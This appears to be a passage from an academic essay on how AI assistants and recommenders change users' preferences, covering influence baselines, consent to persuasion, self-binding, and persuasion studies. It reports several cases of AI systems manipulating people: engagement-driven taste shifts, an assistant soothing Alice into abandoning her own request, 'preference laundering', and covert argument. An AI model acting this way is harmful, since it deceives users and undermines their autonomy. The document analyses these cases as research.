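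Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob, with tired Diana corresponding to his usual self. Any objective that depends only on those numbers must therefore treat the two cases alike. If it protects Bob from conspiracy theories, it also leaves Diana on the couch. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, though Carroll and colleagues note that nudging her could be paternalistic.

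One reply is that the model omits whatever makes the cases different, such as Diana's energetic self having a better claim to speak for her. Carroll and colleagues accept that its description of the cases is incomplete, but doubt that designers could ever collect all the relevant facts and turn them into rewards. For instance, the model can't directly represent a preference about one's own preferences, which may be what separates Diana from Bob.

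The examples assume that the developer knows everything each self wants and how each action will change them, so poor measurement isn't the source of the difficulty either. A real developer has to estimate all of this and also choose whose wants count.

### Random recommendations as a baseline

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to calculate a baseline in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They listed some "safe shifts" that they trusted not to be very harmful, and penalised the system for moving users away from them, rather than trying to define good and bad changes.

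The researchers' crudest definition of a safe preference shift was no shift at all, with users keeping their initial preferences. But they didn't want a system that worked to keep people the same, so they added a second baseline of natural change. Ideally, this would be how someone's tastes would develop if they knew about all the available content and chose freely among it. No such person exists, so the researchers used people who receive random recommendations, which at least removes the system's control over what people see.

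For each item the user picks, the penalty takes the item's value according to the user's actual tastes and subtracts its value according to the tastes they would have had under the baseline. This measures the change in tastes only indirectly. A large difference means that the system is satisfying tastes the user wouldn't have had without it.

In a test on simulated users, a system trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, −0.08 when judged by users' initial tastes and −1.09 when judged by the tastes they would have had with random recommendations. A system trained on all three measures, weighted equally, scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57, which raised the total from 6.33 to 16.05.

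The penalty can change what a system learns to do. The simulation is weaker evidence that the new system is better for users, because the researchers measured improvement with the same sum they trained the system to raise. They had also designed the simulation to reward manipulating users. Carroll and colleagues concede that no list of safe shifts will be complete, and that the method will therefore penalise some harmless systems.

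In the simulation, the random feed also changed users' tastes, but in the opposite direction from the engagement-seeking systems. A system that kept everyone's tastes unchanged would therefore have departed from the "natural" baseline. The effect of a random feed also depends on the catalogue, because users will mostly see celebrity gossip if that is most of what the catalogue contains.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) list several other baselines that social media researchers have used. The most common is probably a feed that shows the newest posts first, and others are a rival recommender system and no platform at all. These baselines could give quite different answers for someone whose friends post about politics all day. In one of their own examples, about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues had to decide what the system would show by default. They chose ordinary news, reasoning that a site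 ranked by users' votes would probably show that, and called the choice somewhat arbitrary.

### Removing the incentive but not the effect

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to make sure that the system gains nothing by changing what users want, rather than penalising the changes themselves.

A recommender can get more clicks by showing people articles that suit their tastes, or by making their tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues want to reward the system only for clicks it gets by suiting existing tastes, so they calculate its reward as if users' preferences had developed as they would have under some default action, whatever the system actually did. Changing those preferences then can't raise the reward.

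They illustrate the idea with a robot whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but someone is standing on the short route beside a river. An ordinary system pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. If the designers calculate the reward as if the person were still on the path, the robot gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short route. Similarly, a recommender could respond to a user's new taste for opera without having any incentive to create it.

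This resembles Hausman and Welch's view that persuasion and manipulation differ in their aims, except that Farquhar and colleagues can check for an incentive without asking whether the system has intentions. The method also leaves an assistant free to give a good argument that happens to change the user's mind. But it suits coaching badly, because a coach that succeeds by making people want to exercise gets no credit for doing so, even though that is what they came for.

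The method also requires the designer to choose a default action as the baseline. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a policy the designer trusts, using a rule for how preferences normally develop, or freezing preferences as they are now. In a simulated recommender, all three slowed the drift in users' tastes by similar amounts, but none stopped it. Simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even a random policy caused some drift.

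Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is enough only where preferences are "stable", meaning that unmotivated side effects are unlikely to do harm. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already hear arguments from many directions. They add that this could fail if the articles a user finds most interesting also happen to radicalise them. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues counted side effects as influence, partly because many real settings don't seem stable.

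### A budget for influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the view that people form many of their preferences through interaction, including with machines. They think a system that never influences anyone is neither possible nor desirable. They criticise ParetoUD for often recommending inaction, and propose limiting how much a system may change people.

At each step, the developer works out the user's expected preferences with the system and their expected preferences under a baseline policy, then measures the distance between them. Call this gap Δ(t). The system must satisfy two conditions:

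- The gaps must not add up to more than a budget, B, so Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B.
- No single gap may exceed a cap, δ, so Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step.

Kanwal and Tran present the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits the distance from the baseline. Suppose the baseline stays at 4 and the cap is 2. A user could jump from 2 to 6 in one step without exceeding the cap, because both values are 2 away from the baseline. A user who moved gradually to 7 over several years would exceed it.

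The formula also compares averages. If an assistant's advice were equally likely to make someone two points keener on a career in law or two points less keen, their expected preference wouldn't change and the measured influence would be zero. The advice would count as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, which compares whole distributions.

Kanwal and Tran leave others to choose the baseline, the budget, the cap and the measure of distance, and acknowledge that these choices are partly value judgements. They suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings, but in education they would consider comparing the system with a human tutor.

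### Coaching someone to exercise

Suppose Leila asks an assistant to coach her into wanting to exercise. She rates that desire from 0 to 10 once a week, and with coaching her rating rises from 2 to 6 in five weeks. The developer could compare the final rating with what it would have been without coaching, with her starting point, or with what a human coach would have achieved.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Summed gap from the first row |
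|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila with the assistant's coaching | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | |
| Baseline of no coaching | 2 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 12.5 |
| Baseline of her starting point | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Baseline of a human coach | 2 | 2.75 | 3.5 | 4.25 | 5 | 2.5 |

With a budget of 6, a developer who compares Leila with her uncoached self must forbid the coaching. A developer who compares her with a human coach's client can allow it and have more than half the budget left. Leila's ratings and the assistant's conduct are the same in both cases.

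With no coaching as the baseline, the assistant could still help a little. If her wish rose steadily by 0.35 a week, the gaps would add up to exactly 6, and she would finish at 3.4 instead of 6.

Under the human-coach baseline, an assistant can exceed the budget by saying nothing. If it stays silent, Leila's wish falls to 1 while the baseline rises to 5, and the summed gap is 10. A developer who used this baseline would have to treat an assistant that left her alone as having too much influence on her. That sounds absurd if influence means something the assistant does to her, but it makes sense if the developer thinks a coach who says nothing has let the client down.

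The sum also penalises a change more the longer it lasts. If Leila stays at 6 and the human coach's client stays at 5, each further week adds another 1, and the total passes 6 in the ninth week even though her wish has stopped changing. A budget is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer specifies the period it covers. It can also favour a brief burst of enthusiasm over a modest change that she keeps, although most people who hire a coach want the lasting change.

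These numbers would be the same if Leila had not asked for coaching and the assistant had influenced her without permission.

### When the natural course is harmful

Leila's falling interest in exercise is a mild problem, but Kanwal and Tran acknowledge a more serious one. They say a baseline of no intervention is suitable for limiting manipulation but isn't enough where people's existing preferences reflect harm, such as discrimination, addiction or violence. In such cases, preserving someone's agency may require intervention.

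If a man's gambling is getting worse, a baseline of what would happen without the assistant includes the worsening. An assistant that helped him want to stop would build up a large penalty, while one that chatted pleasantly about the odds on tomorrow's races might build up almost none. The objection applies even if the developer has measured correctly, because the assistant that helps has changed him more.

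The obvious fix is a better baseline, such as how his wants would develop with good treatment. But the developer must then decide which of his preferences are symptoms. Most people would agree that an addict's cravings are. It is harder to say whether a woman's wish to give up her career for her family reflects unfair pressure or her own values, and a developer who guesses wrong would build the mistake into the definition of no influence. A company could also choose a baseline that suits it. For example, a gym chain could compare its assistant with an unusually pushy personal trainer and report that the assistant hardly influences anyone.

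### The case for keeping baselines

Carroll and colleagues recognise that doing nothing is hard to define in practice, but they defend the do-nothing policy as a tool for analysing systems in theory. This seems right, because any claim that an assistant changed someone depends on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Medical researchers compare a drug with a placebo without assuming that the placebo is good for patients. Similarly, a developer can report that Leila's wish to exercise ended up 5 points above the no-coaching baseline and let her say whether she is pleased.

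The developer makes a value judgement by putting the gap into the training score. The assistant then learns to stay near the baseline, which makes the baseline a target, and the developer has to explain why users' wants should stay near it. "It's what would have happened anyway" explains this only to someone who already thinks that what would have happened anyway deserves protection. Ivanković and Moles made this point about James, the expert who leaves the cafeteria's layout as he finds it.

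Carroll and colleagues also argue that developers should be even more careful about influence where the do-nothing policy is especially hard to define. This is a sensible reason to delay releasing a system whose effects nobody can estimate. It is less useful for choosing how the system should behave, because being careful usually means staying close to inaction, and here nobody knows what counts as inaction. In Leila's case, whether silence seems careful or neglectful depends on the baseline.

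A developer could deal with some of this uncertainty by calculating the gap from several reasonable baselines and forbidding only what is far from all of them. If an assistant shamed Leila into rating her wish to exercise at 10 from the second week on, her ratings would be far from where she started, where she would have been without coaching, and anything a decent human coach would achieve, so this would be forbidden. The coaching she asked for would be allowed because its results are close to a human coach's. But an assistant that used flattery to get her to 6 in the same five weeks would get exactly the same score and also be allowed, so the developer would still need a separate rule about methods.

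## Users who ask to be persuaded, coached or challenged

A separate rule about methods would stop an assistant from flattering Leila into wanting to exercise, but the training score would still not reflect her request for coaching. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, find the same flaw in penalties on shifted tastes and in methods that remove the incentive to shift them. Researchers can trace what caused a change in someone's tastes without knowing whether the person welcomed it.

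The autonomy objection is strongest for people like Leila. A developer can tell users who never asked for influence that it is leaving their minds alone, but Leila has said she doesn't want her mind left alone.

### Wanting to want something else

In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires to do things from desires about those desires. Lecture notes from Pomona College define his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt illustrates the difference between second-order desires and volitions with a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' cravings, to understand them, but does not want to take the drug.

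Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict who craves a drug but wants the craving not to move him. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he has rejected, so Frankfurt says his will isn't free. An assistant that helped him stop would change his preferences and, on this view, make him freer. Blocking the assistant from changing his preferences would leave him with the craving he wants to lose.

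How the change comes about may matter too. Frankfurt says that people can feel unfree if they realise that the agreement between their desires is "not [their] own doing but only a happy chance". The Pomona College notes raise a doubt about this, since upbringing, which nobody controls, might have produced the agreement. If Frankfurt is right, a coach who works with the addict gives him a part in bringing about that agreement, which a pill slipped into his coffee wouldn't.

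It isn't obvious why a person's desires about their own desires should be decisive. The philosopher Piper objects that stopping at the second level, or the fifth, is arbitrary without good grounds for it, however firmly someone decides to stop there. According to Scanlon, Frankfurt's later articles put more weight on which of these higher desires a person identifies with wholeheartedly. But a wholehearted desire can still be unwise. A gay man raised in a strict church may wholeheartedly wish that he weren't attracted to men, and he would probably be freer if he lost the wish than if he lost the attraction. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, add that a weak second-order preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order one. Someone who loves pop songs and vaguely wishes they liked opera hasn't asked to have their love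 of pop songs removed.

Ashton and Franklin apply these ideas to recommender systems. They call a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference, and they separate three things that a person might care about:

- **The preferences they have now.** Someone who enjoys a film and wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure.
- **The preferences they will have later.** One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and would like to like them. This isn't the same as disapproving of a present taste, because people can have a guilty pleasure without wanting to lose it.
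- **How their preferences change.** A person might be happy to acquire a taste for mushrooms by trying recipes, but not by hypnosis. People generally welcome learning and self-development. Manipulation, as Ashton and Franklin describe it, happens without permission and reduces autonomy, even if its target knows about it.

A system can fail people by changing them in ways they don't want. Blocks guard against this, but they can also deny people a change they do want, which Ashton and Franklin say could trap them in an unwanted state. Ashton and Franklin conclude that preventing a system from changing anyone's preferences is undesirable, because in many situations users consent to the change. If a system could predict how a recommendation would change someone, it could ask them first, a little like the ratings that warn viewers about a film's content.

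They give no figures for how often users consent, and a click on a video is poor evidence of consent. An assistant can get better evidence because its users can say in words what they want. But what users authorise, and how well they understand it, varies greatly between requests.

### "Give me the best case against my view"

A user who asks an assistant to challenge a view agrees to hear arguments against it, but not to be convinced by them or to have the assistant argue about anything else. They may not want to change their mind, but want their view to have survived criticism.

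The user can't know the arguments beforehand, or there would be little point in asking. But they know what an argument is and can examine each one as they read it. They can also stop reading at any time, and if they change their mind, they can go back and check the reasons. They can't choose to forget an argument, though. Someone who asks for the best case against staying married may remember it during every quarrel. The same is true of novels and frank friends, and few people think that adults need protection from those.

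"Best" could mean the soundest case or the one most likely to work. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) counts influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. An assistant that picked the arguments most likely to sway this user could therefore end up manipulating them while doing what they asked. It should take "best" to mean soundest unless the user says otherwise, and say how strong it thinks the case is if the user wants to know. If it does this, it is hard to see how a developer could justify a block to this user, and OpenAI's current rules already permit the request.

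### "Coach me to stop smoking and don't let me off"

Suppose Marta sends this message. She is agreeing to reminders, some pressure, and an assistant that won't accept her excuses. She can be fairly well informed, because she knows what cravings feel like and millions of people have already given up smoking. She also already believes that being a non-smoker would be good. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this sort of project self-cultivation. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) gives the example of someone who values health and joins a gym, expecting to become inclined to exercise.

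Withdrawing consent is harder, because Marta has told the assistant in advance to ignore her if she tries. On Wednesday she writes, "Forget it, I've changed my mind." This could mean that she has thought it over or that she wants a cigarette.

The philosopher Jon Elster made a story from Homer the standard example of this kind of self-binding. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. When he does beg, they are surely right to keep rowing, because he predicted what he would say and why, the danger is deadly, and everyone can tell when the ship has passed the island and it is safe to untie him.

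Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether the assistant should respect her original preference or her present autonomy.

The answer depends partly on what happened between Alice's two messages. If she had a long day and skipped lunch, her second message is what her first was meant to guard against. If two years have passed and her health problems have gone, the reason for her first request has gone too, and an assistant that still refuses is holding her to wishes she has outgrown. The answer also depends on what she says. "I know, but I'm starving" suggests that she still holds the earlier wish and is failing to act on it, while "I'm tired of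 being someone who worries about every meal" suggests that the wish itself has changed.

The assistant could misread either message. On the account of autonomy as authority, a request has authority because it comes from the person, so a request to stop has authority too. The earlier request can take priority only because Alice gave it priority, and she probably wasn't thinking of the next two years when she did.

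Economists have long known that people who don't trust themselves look for someone else to enforce their plans. Carroll and colleagues cite Thomas Schelling's work on this and note that an AI system, unlike a human helper, can credibly commit to carrying out a plan if the person can't switch it off. That makes it a better enforcer than a friend, who may relent, but also a more dangerous one, because it might hold the person to the plan even in an emergency, when a friend would let them abandon it.

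A short delay is a reasonable compromise. The owner of Schmidt's sweet cupboard could get the key back with a day's notice, and Marta could choose similar terms on Sunday. If she later asks to stop the coaching, the assistant reminds her of what she wrote, continues for 24 hours, and then does as she says. Someone who wants a stricter commitment will find this too weak, since one cigarette on Wednesday night may undo the effort. But an assistant that can only talk cannot keep cigarettes from her anyway. The delay gives a craving time to pass, and if Marta still wants to stop the coaching on Thursday, that is decent evidence that she means it.

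### "Use whatever works on me and don't tell me when"

Sunstein imagines an alcoholic who tells his wife that he is trying to quit and that she should use any technique she can think of, including manipulation. Sunstein quotes the political theorist T. M. Wilkinson, who says that if someone consents to manipulation in the right kind of way, it is at least consistent with their autonomy and might even enhance it. Sunstein finds this persuasive. The man has, on reflection, asked for help against his impulses, and if his choices are a fair guide to his welfare, then his choice to ask for this help is too.

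Elsewhere Sunstein asks why anyone who cared about a person would manipulate them when they could try persuasion. The alcoholic can reasonably answer that persuasion wouldn't help, because he already accepts every reason for giving up drink. A technique that bypasses his judgement is less insulting when he has already made up his mind. It would be much worse if his wife used it to settle a question he was still considering.

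A user who asks not to be told which methods the assistant is using has agreed to an aim and to an open-ended set of methods. He can't be informed about each method, but he can be informed about the arrangement. Patients in a drug trial accept something similar when they agree not to know whether they are getting the drug or a placebo. They can do this safely because a committee has approved both and because they can leave. A developer could provide equivalent protections by telling the user what kinds of technique the assistant might use and what it will never do, such as lie about medical facts or exploit a bereavement. It could also have the assistant remind him every few weeks that the arrangement is still in force, since he can't withdraw from it if he has forgotten it.

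Without such limits, a developer could stretch general consent to cover almost anything. Sunstein similarly argues that people who know advertisers are trying to sell them things have not thereby consented to every imaginable form of manipulation. The alcoholic's wife may hide the bottles and invite only his sober friends to dinner, but his consent would not excuse her for falsely telling him that their daughter never wants to see him again. He also gave that consent to someone who has known him for years and who suffers when he drinks. He might not have given it to a company that earns more the longer he subscribes, if he had thought about that incentive.

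Franklin and colleagues report a deeper objection from the philosopher Ben Colburn, that subliminal methods interfere with autonomy because people who weren't aware of the process can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. This objection applies only partly to the alcoholic. If he goes off whisky, he will know that it happened because he asked the assistant to work on him, though not how the assistant did it. The assistant could keep a record of what it did and show it to him when he has been sober for some months. Sunstein thinks that a justified sense of betrayal afterwards is often the mark of manipulation, and seeing the record would let the user find out whether he feels betrayed.

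Keeping the record would also restrain the assistant's methods if its developer trained it on how users reacted to reading such records. But a user who objected to a method would learn of it only after the assistant had used it. For most aims, users would lose little by knowing what the assistant was doing, so a developer could reasonably reserve hidden methods for cases like addiction, where people's impulses conflict most with their reflective judgement.

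### "Make me believe in God"

Marta knows what not smoking is like, at least from her childhood, but a user who asks an assistant to make them believe in God may be asking for something they can't yet imagine. They have consented to a result without specifying how the assistant should bring it about.

Asking for help to believe in God is an unusual request, because wanting a belief to be true is no evidence for it. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal advised people who wanted faith but couldn't find it to act like believers, by taking holy water and having masses said, until they believed. An assistant could suggest something similar, offer the best arguments for God's existence, or work on the user's loneliness and fear of death. Which of these would help depends on why the user wants to believe. One user might want to share a spouse's faith, another might miss the hymns, and a third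 might suspect they're missing something that believers have noticed.

Callard's account of aspiration fits the third person best. An aspirant is someone trying to acquire a value they don't yet have, and Callard's examples include religion, hobbies, careers and relationships. Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson to show why it is puzzling that anyone could do this. If the new value follows from values you already hold, you are only working out the implications of who you were. If it doesn't, it may be new, but you can't have brought it about for reasons of your own.

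Deciding that you ought to value something doesn't solve the problem, because you may still not value it. Callard's solution is that the aspirant takes guidance from the person she is trying to become, whom she understands badly at first and better as she goes along. In Callard's *Proleptic Reasons*, someone learning to appreciate classical music knows that she is missing much of its value and wants to improve. She has a reason to keep listening, even though she can't yet fully say what that reason is.

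The aspirant doesn't fit Frankfurt's scheme well. His unwilling addict fully identifies with one side of his conflict and rejects the other. The aspirant is partly committed to both sides of hers, and Callard says she neither identifies with the outlook she is acquiring nor feels alienated from it. So an assistant can't find out what she really wants by asking for her considered view, because she is still forming it.

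L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience explains why this user's consent can't be fully informed. Some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Paul's best-known example is having a first child. Childless people can read about parenthood and talk to parents, but they can't know what it will be like for them, and they can't rely on their present preferences to judge it, because parenthood will change those preferences. Religious conversion seems similar. An unbeliever can learn what believers do on Sundays without learning what it is like to pray and think that someone is listening.

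People often choose to change themselves without knowing what the new life will be like, and it would be odd to call them all foolish. If informed consent required that knowledge, nobody could consent to becoming a parent, a monk or a serious musician. Refusing has the same problem, since a person who turns down parenthood doesn't know what they are turning down. Carroll and colleagues take both Callard and Paul to hold that decisions which change the self have no rational basis. But Callard's own view is that a long effort to learn a new value can be rational as a whole, even though no single decision can be justified by the preferences the person has when making it.

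*Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, shows how her account bears on consent. Earlier writers on big decisions assumed that a person deliberates, decides to be changed, and is then carried along by the transformation. Callard disagrees, because the aspirant has to keep working at the change. She can therefore keep consenting, a little at a time, as she understands more of what she is consenting to.

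Callard says that parents, teachers and lovers "assist, rather than substitute for" the person's own activity. An assistant could do the same for the would-be believer. It might suggest that she read Augustine or attend a service, ask her afterwards what she made of it, and give her the standard objections when she wants them. She could stop after any of these steps. An assistant that took "make me" literally and engineered the belief would do the work for her. It would also take away her chance to withdraw, because once she believed, she would probably not want to. If she later learned that her faith came from messages timed for evenings when she was lonely, she might well lose it.

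### If the assistant shaped the request

A user's meta-preferences (their wishes about their own wishes) can also come from the assistant. Ashton and Franklin admit that a system which respects meta-preferences could still manipulate people by changing the meta-preferences first, though they don't know how easy this would be. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system that gradually shifts users' wishes towards its own objectives while appearing to serve them. For example, an assistant might spend three months remarking on how scattered a user seems, until he asks for the premium coaching plan, and a record of the conversation would show that he asked for it.

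Ashton and Franklin give some reason to think this would be difficult. Meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, so a new burger restaurant may change what you want for lunch without changing your wish to be healthy. But they say a chronic illness can change such wishes, and months of intimate conversation about what sort of person you are might also change them. A recommender system that only chooses videos has fewer ways to raise that subject.

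Another reply is that a request isn't invalid just because outside influence prompted it. If Marta wants to stop smoking because her doctor kept nagging her, the wish is still hers. But it is hard to distinguish her case from that of the premium coaching plan. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in people's moral preferences, finds that it is hard to tell why an individual changed, even with records of their choices over time. A developer therefore can't expect to tell the two kinds of case apart for each user.

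The company can look for patterns in what users request. Carroll and colleagues describe a theory by the economist David George, who uses people's second-order preferences to judge whether a change has made them better off. George thinks this works as long as the second-order preferences don't change in tandem with the first-order ones. If a company sells coaching, and thousands of its users come to want both more coaching and to be people who want coaching, it should be suspicious. Requests that users make in their first conversation, or about subjects the assistant has never raised, are much safer. The risk that an assistant will create the requests it then acts on is a good reason to stop it from soliciting them, but a weaker reason to refuse requests that users bring with them.

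### Being glad afterwards

One way to try to settle doubtful cases is to ask people later whether they are glad of the influence. Paul and Sunstein have proposed this for nudges, which they consider legitimate if the people nudged judge afterwards that they are better off. Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, so he wants people's agreement beforehand as well.

Carroll and colleagues continue Alice's story to show how this could happen. The assistant's developer trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it ignores her original request and supports her fast-food habit. She ends up truly content, though the outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

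They call a score based only on people's final judgements a "carte blanche" for influence, and the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories supports this. If only Bob's final judgement counts, converting him scores higher than doing nothing after one step instead of three, because the converted Bob rates the conspiracy theories at +100, while his usual self would have rated doing nothing at only +10.

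Kanwal and Tran include a test of this kind among their limits on influence. They write τ for everything that happens to a person over the period and θ_T for the person's preferences at the end of it. They then require that

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D measures how dissatisfied the person is, looking back, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the developer will tolerate. D is high if the person would by then have preferred some readily available alternative. On its own, this condition would pass the assistant that soothed Alice.

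Kanwal and Tran don't rely on it alone. They also limit inner conflict. The developer measures how far a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values point to different actions at each step, adds up the disagreement over time, and caps the total. The cap wouldn't rule out what Alice's assistant did either, since she was in conflict when she worried about her health and isn't now. It might even penalise good coaching. Callard describes aspirants as being in conflict by nature, and a smoker who is trying to quit has more inner conflict than one who has stopped caring. An assistant could comply most easily by talking Marta out of wanting to quit.

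Later judgements are still useful if developers give regret more weight than approval. Approval is weak evidence because influence that changes people's standards usually makes them more likely to approve of it. It counts for more when the person knows what the assistant did and has spent some time away from it. Pettigrew also asks people to give some weight in their judgements to what they value at other times. That would help a hungry Alice, who may remember that she will care about her health again tomorrow, but it helps a convert less, because her earlier self could only have guessed at what she was approving.

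### Requests made in distress

A developer might reasonably doubt that some explicit requests express a settled judgement. For example, a man whose girlfriend has left him might ask an assistant at two in the morning to make him stop loving her. Another user might ask it to tell her every day that she is lazy, because she thinks she deserves it.

Distress alone can't disqualify a user's request. Many people give up smoking because a scan has frightened them, and the fear helps them see the risk clearly. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Philosophers often define what someone really wants as what they would want if they were calm, fully informed and had time to think, but Franklin and colleagues hold that choosing this standard already takes a side on which of a person's preferences should count.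 A developer who always goes by what users would want when calm is therefore making that choice for them.

The assistant can avoid most of the problem by being more cautious about changes that are harder to undo. If the man asks for reasons to think he will get over her, the assistant can give them at once. If he wants a month-long programme to turn his love into contempt, it can talk to him that night and ask him again at the weekend whether he still wants it. Feinberg's soft paternalism would allow that delay, and waiting a few days does him little harm.

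Dependence is harder to deal with because it gets worse over time. Someone who began by asking for the best case against one opinion may, a year later, ask the assistant to challenge every decision before they make it. Each request is calm, clear and easy to withdraw, yet the user may be losing the ability to manage without the assistant. Callard's distinction between assisting and substituting helps here, because a good coach's clients should usually come to need less coaching. An assistant could raise the subject if a user seems to need more. If the user still wants to carry on, it isn't clear what would entitle a developer to refuse, since people also depend on spouses, priests and personal trainers.

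### When a request is enough

A request seems to make influence legitimate, in the sense that the resulting change respects the person's autonomy, when five conditions hold:

1. The user asked for the influence, and the assistant didn't guess that they wanted it.
2. The request covers the methods as well as the aim.
3. The user understands what kind of influence it is and what it might change, as far as anyone could beforehand.
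4. The user can call it off, after at most a short delay that they chose themselves.
5. The request isn't the product of manipulation by the assistant, or of a state that will have passed by the morning.

The request for the best case against one's view can easily meet all of these. The others depend on conditions that people dispute.

Sunstein would relax the first condition, since he thinks consent can be implicit when there is good reason to believe the person would agree if asked. But he adds that it may make sense to insist on explicit consent when that belief could be wrong. An assistant can ask the user in one sentence, so it has little reason to infer consent.

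The second is the most contested. Wilkinson and Sunstein would let a person consent to methods they won't recognise at the time, but anyone who accepts Colburn's argument will doubt that this preserves autonomy. So the alcoholic's request remains a hard case even with a list of forbidden techniques and a record to read later.

As worded, the third condition requires people to know only what they can about their new life, and relies on their being able to reconsider as they learn more. If it required them to know what that life would be like, Paul's argument would rule out help with religious conversion and much else that people value. Someone who thinks consent must be given in full at the start will find the condition too lenient.

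Defenders of self-binding will say that the fourth defeats the purpose, because Ulysses would have drowned if his crew had let him change his mind after a short delay. They have a point when the danger is grave and certain to pass. Most commitments that people ask assistants to hold them to don't involve that kind of danger, and an assistant is much worse than a ship's crew at noticing when the situation has changed.

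Hardly anyone denies in principle that an assistant's influence can invalidate a user's request to be persuaded, but people disagree about how much influence that takes and who should have to prove it. Asking users to show that their wishes are their own would be humiliating, and few people could do it. The developer holds the records and chose the training, so it is fairer to ask the developer to show that its assistant hasn't been producing the requests it grants.

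## What studies show about influence on users and how users judge it

A developer needs to know how much conversations with an assistant change people's minds before it can tell whether its assistant is causing the requests it grants. Researchers have measured this carefully for political opinions, but much less for wishes like Leila's to want exercise. They also know more about how users rate an assistant on the day they use it than about how users judge its influence after living with the results.

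### Fourteen minutes with a persuasive model

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

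The researchers gave the models strong competition. They recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters picked the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. There were also 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The models still moved people further than any group of humans did:

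| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | Extra points for the AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. People also changed their views more in conversations that contained more checkable claims. The unrestricted models made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the restricted ones made about 12.

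These participants mostly couldn't assess what the models told them, even though changing minds with factual claims looks like rational persuasion. Few people could check 37 claims in 15 minutes. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up had almost no connection with the share of its claims that were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

So a user's authority to decide whose arguments to hear doesn't protect them much against bad arguments. This supports strict rules about accuracy, and perhaps shorter replies, more than a block on persuasion. A developer could reduce an assistant's persuasiveness to that of a good human debater while still letting it argue for any position.

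In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Those who talked to a model gave about 21p more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more. The models can therefore affect what people do as well as what they tell researchers, at least when little is at stake.

Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. They also found no effect on a new decision about donating. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, reports that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. But these participants stopped talking to the models when the study ended, whereas someone's own assistant can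 return to a subject every week.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of repeated persuasion attempts by an assistant. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

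Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects equal shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through such a conversation.

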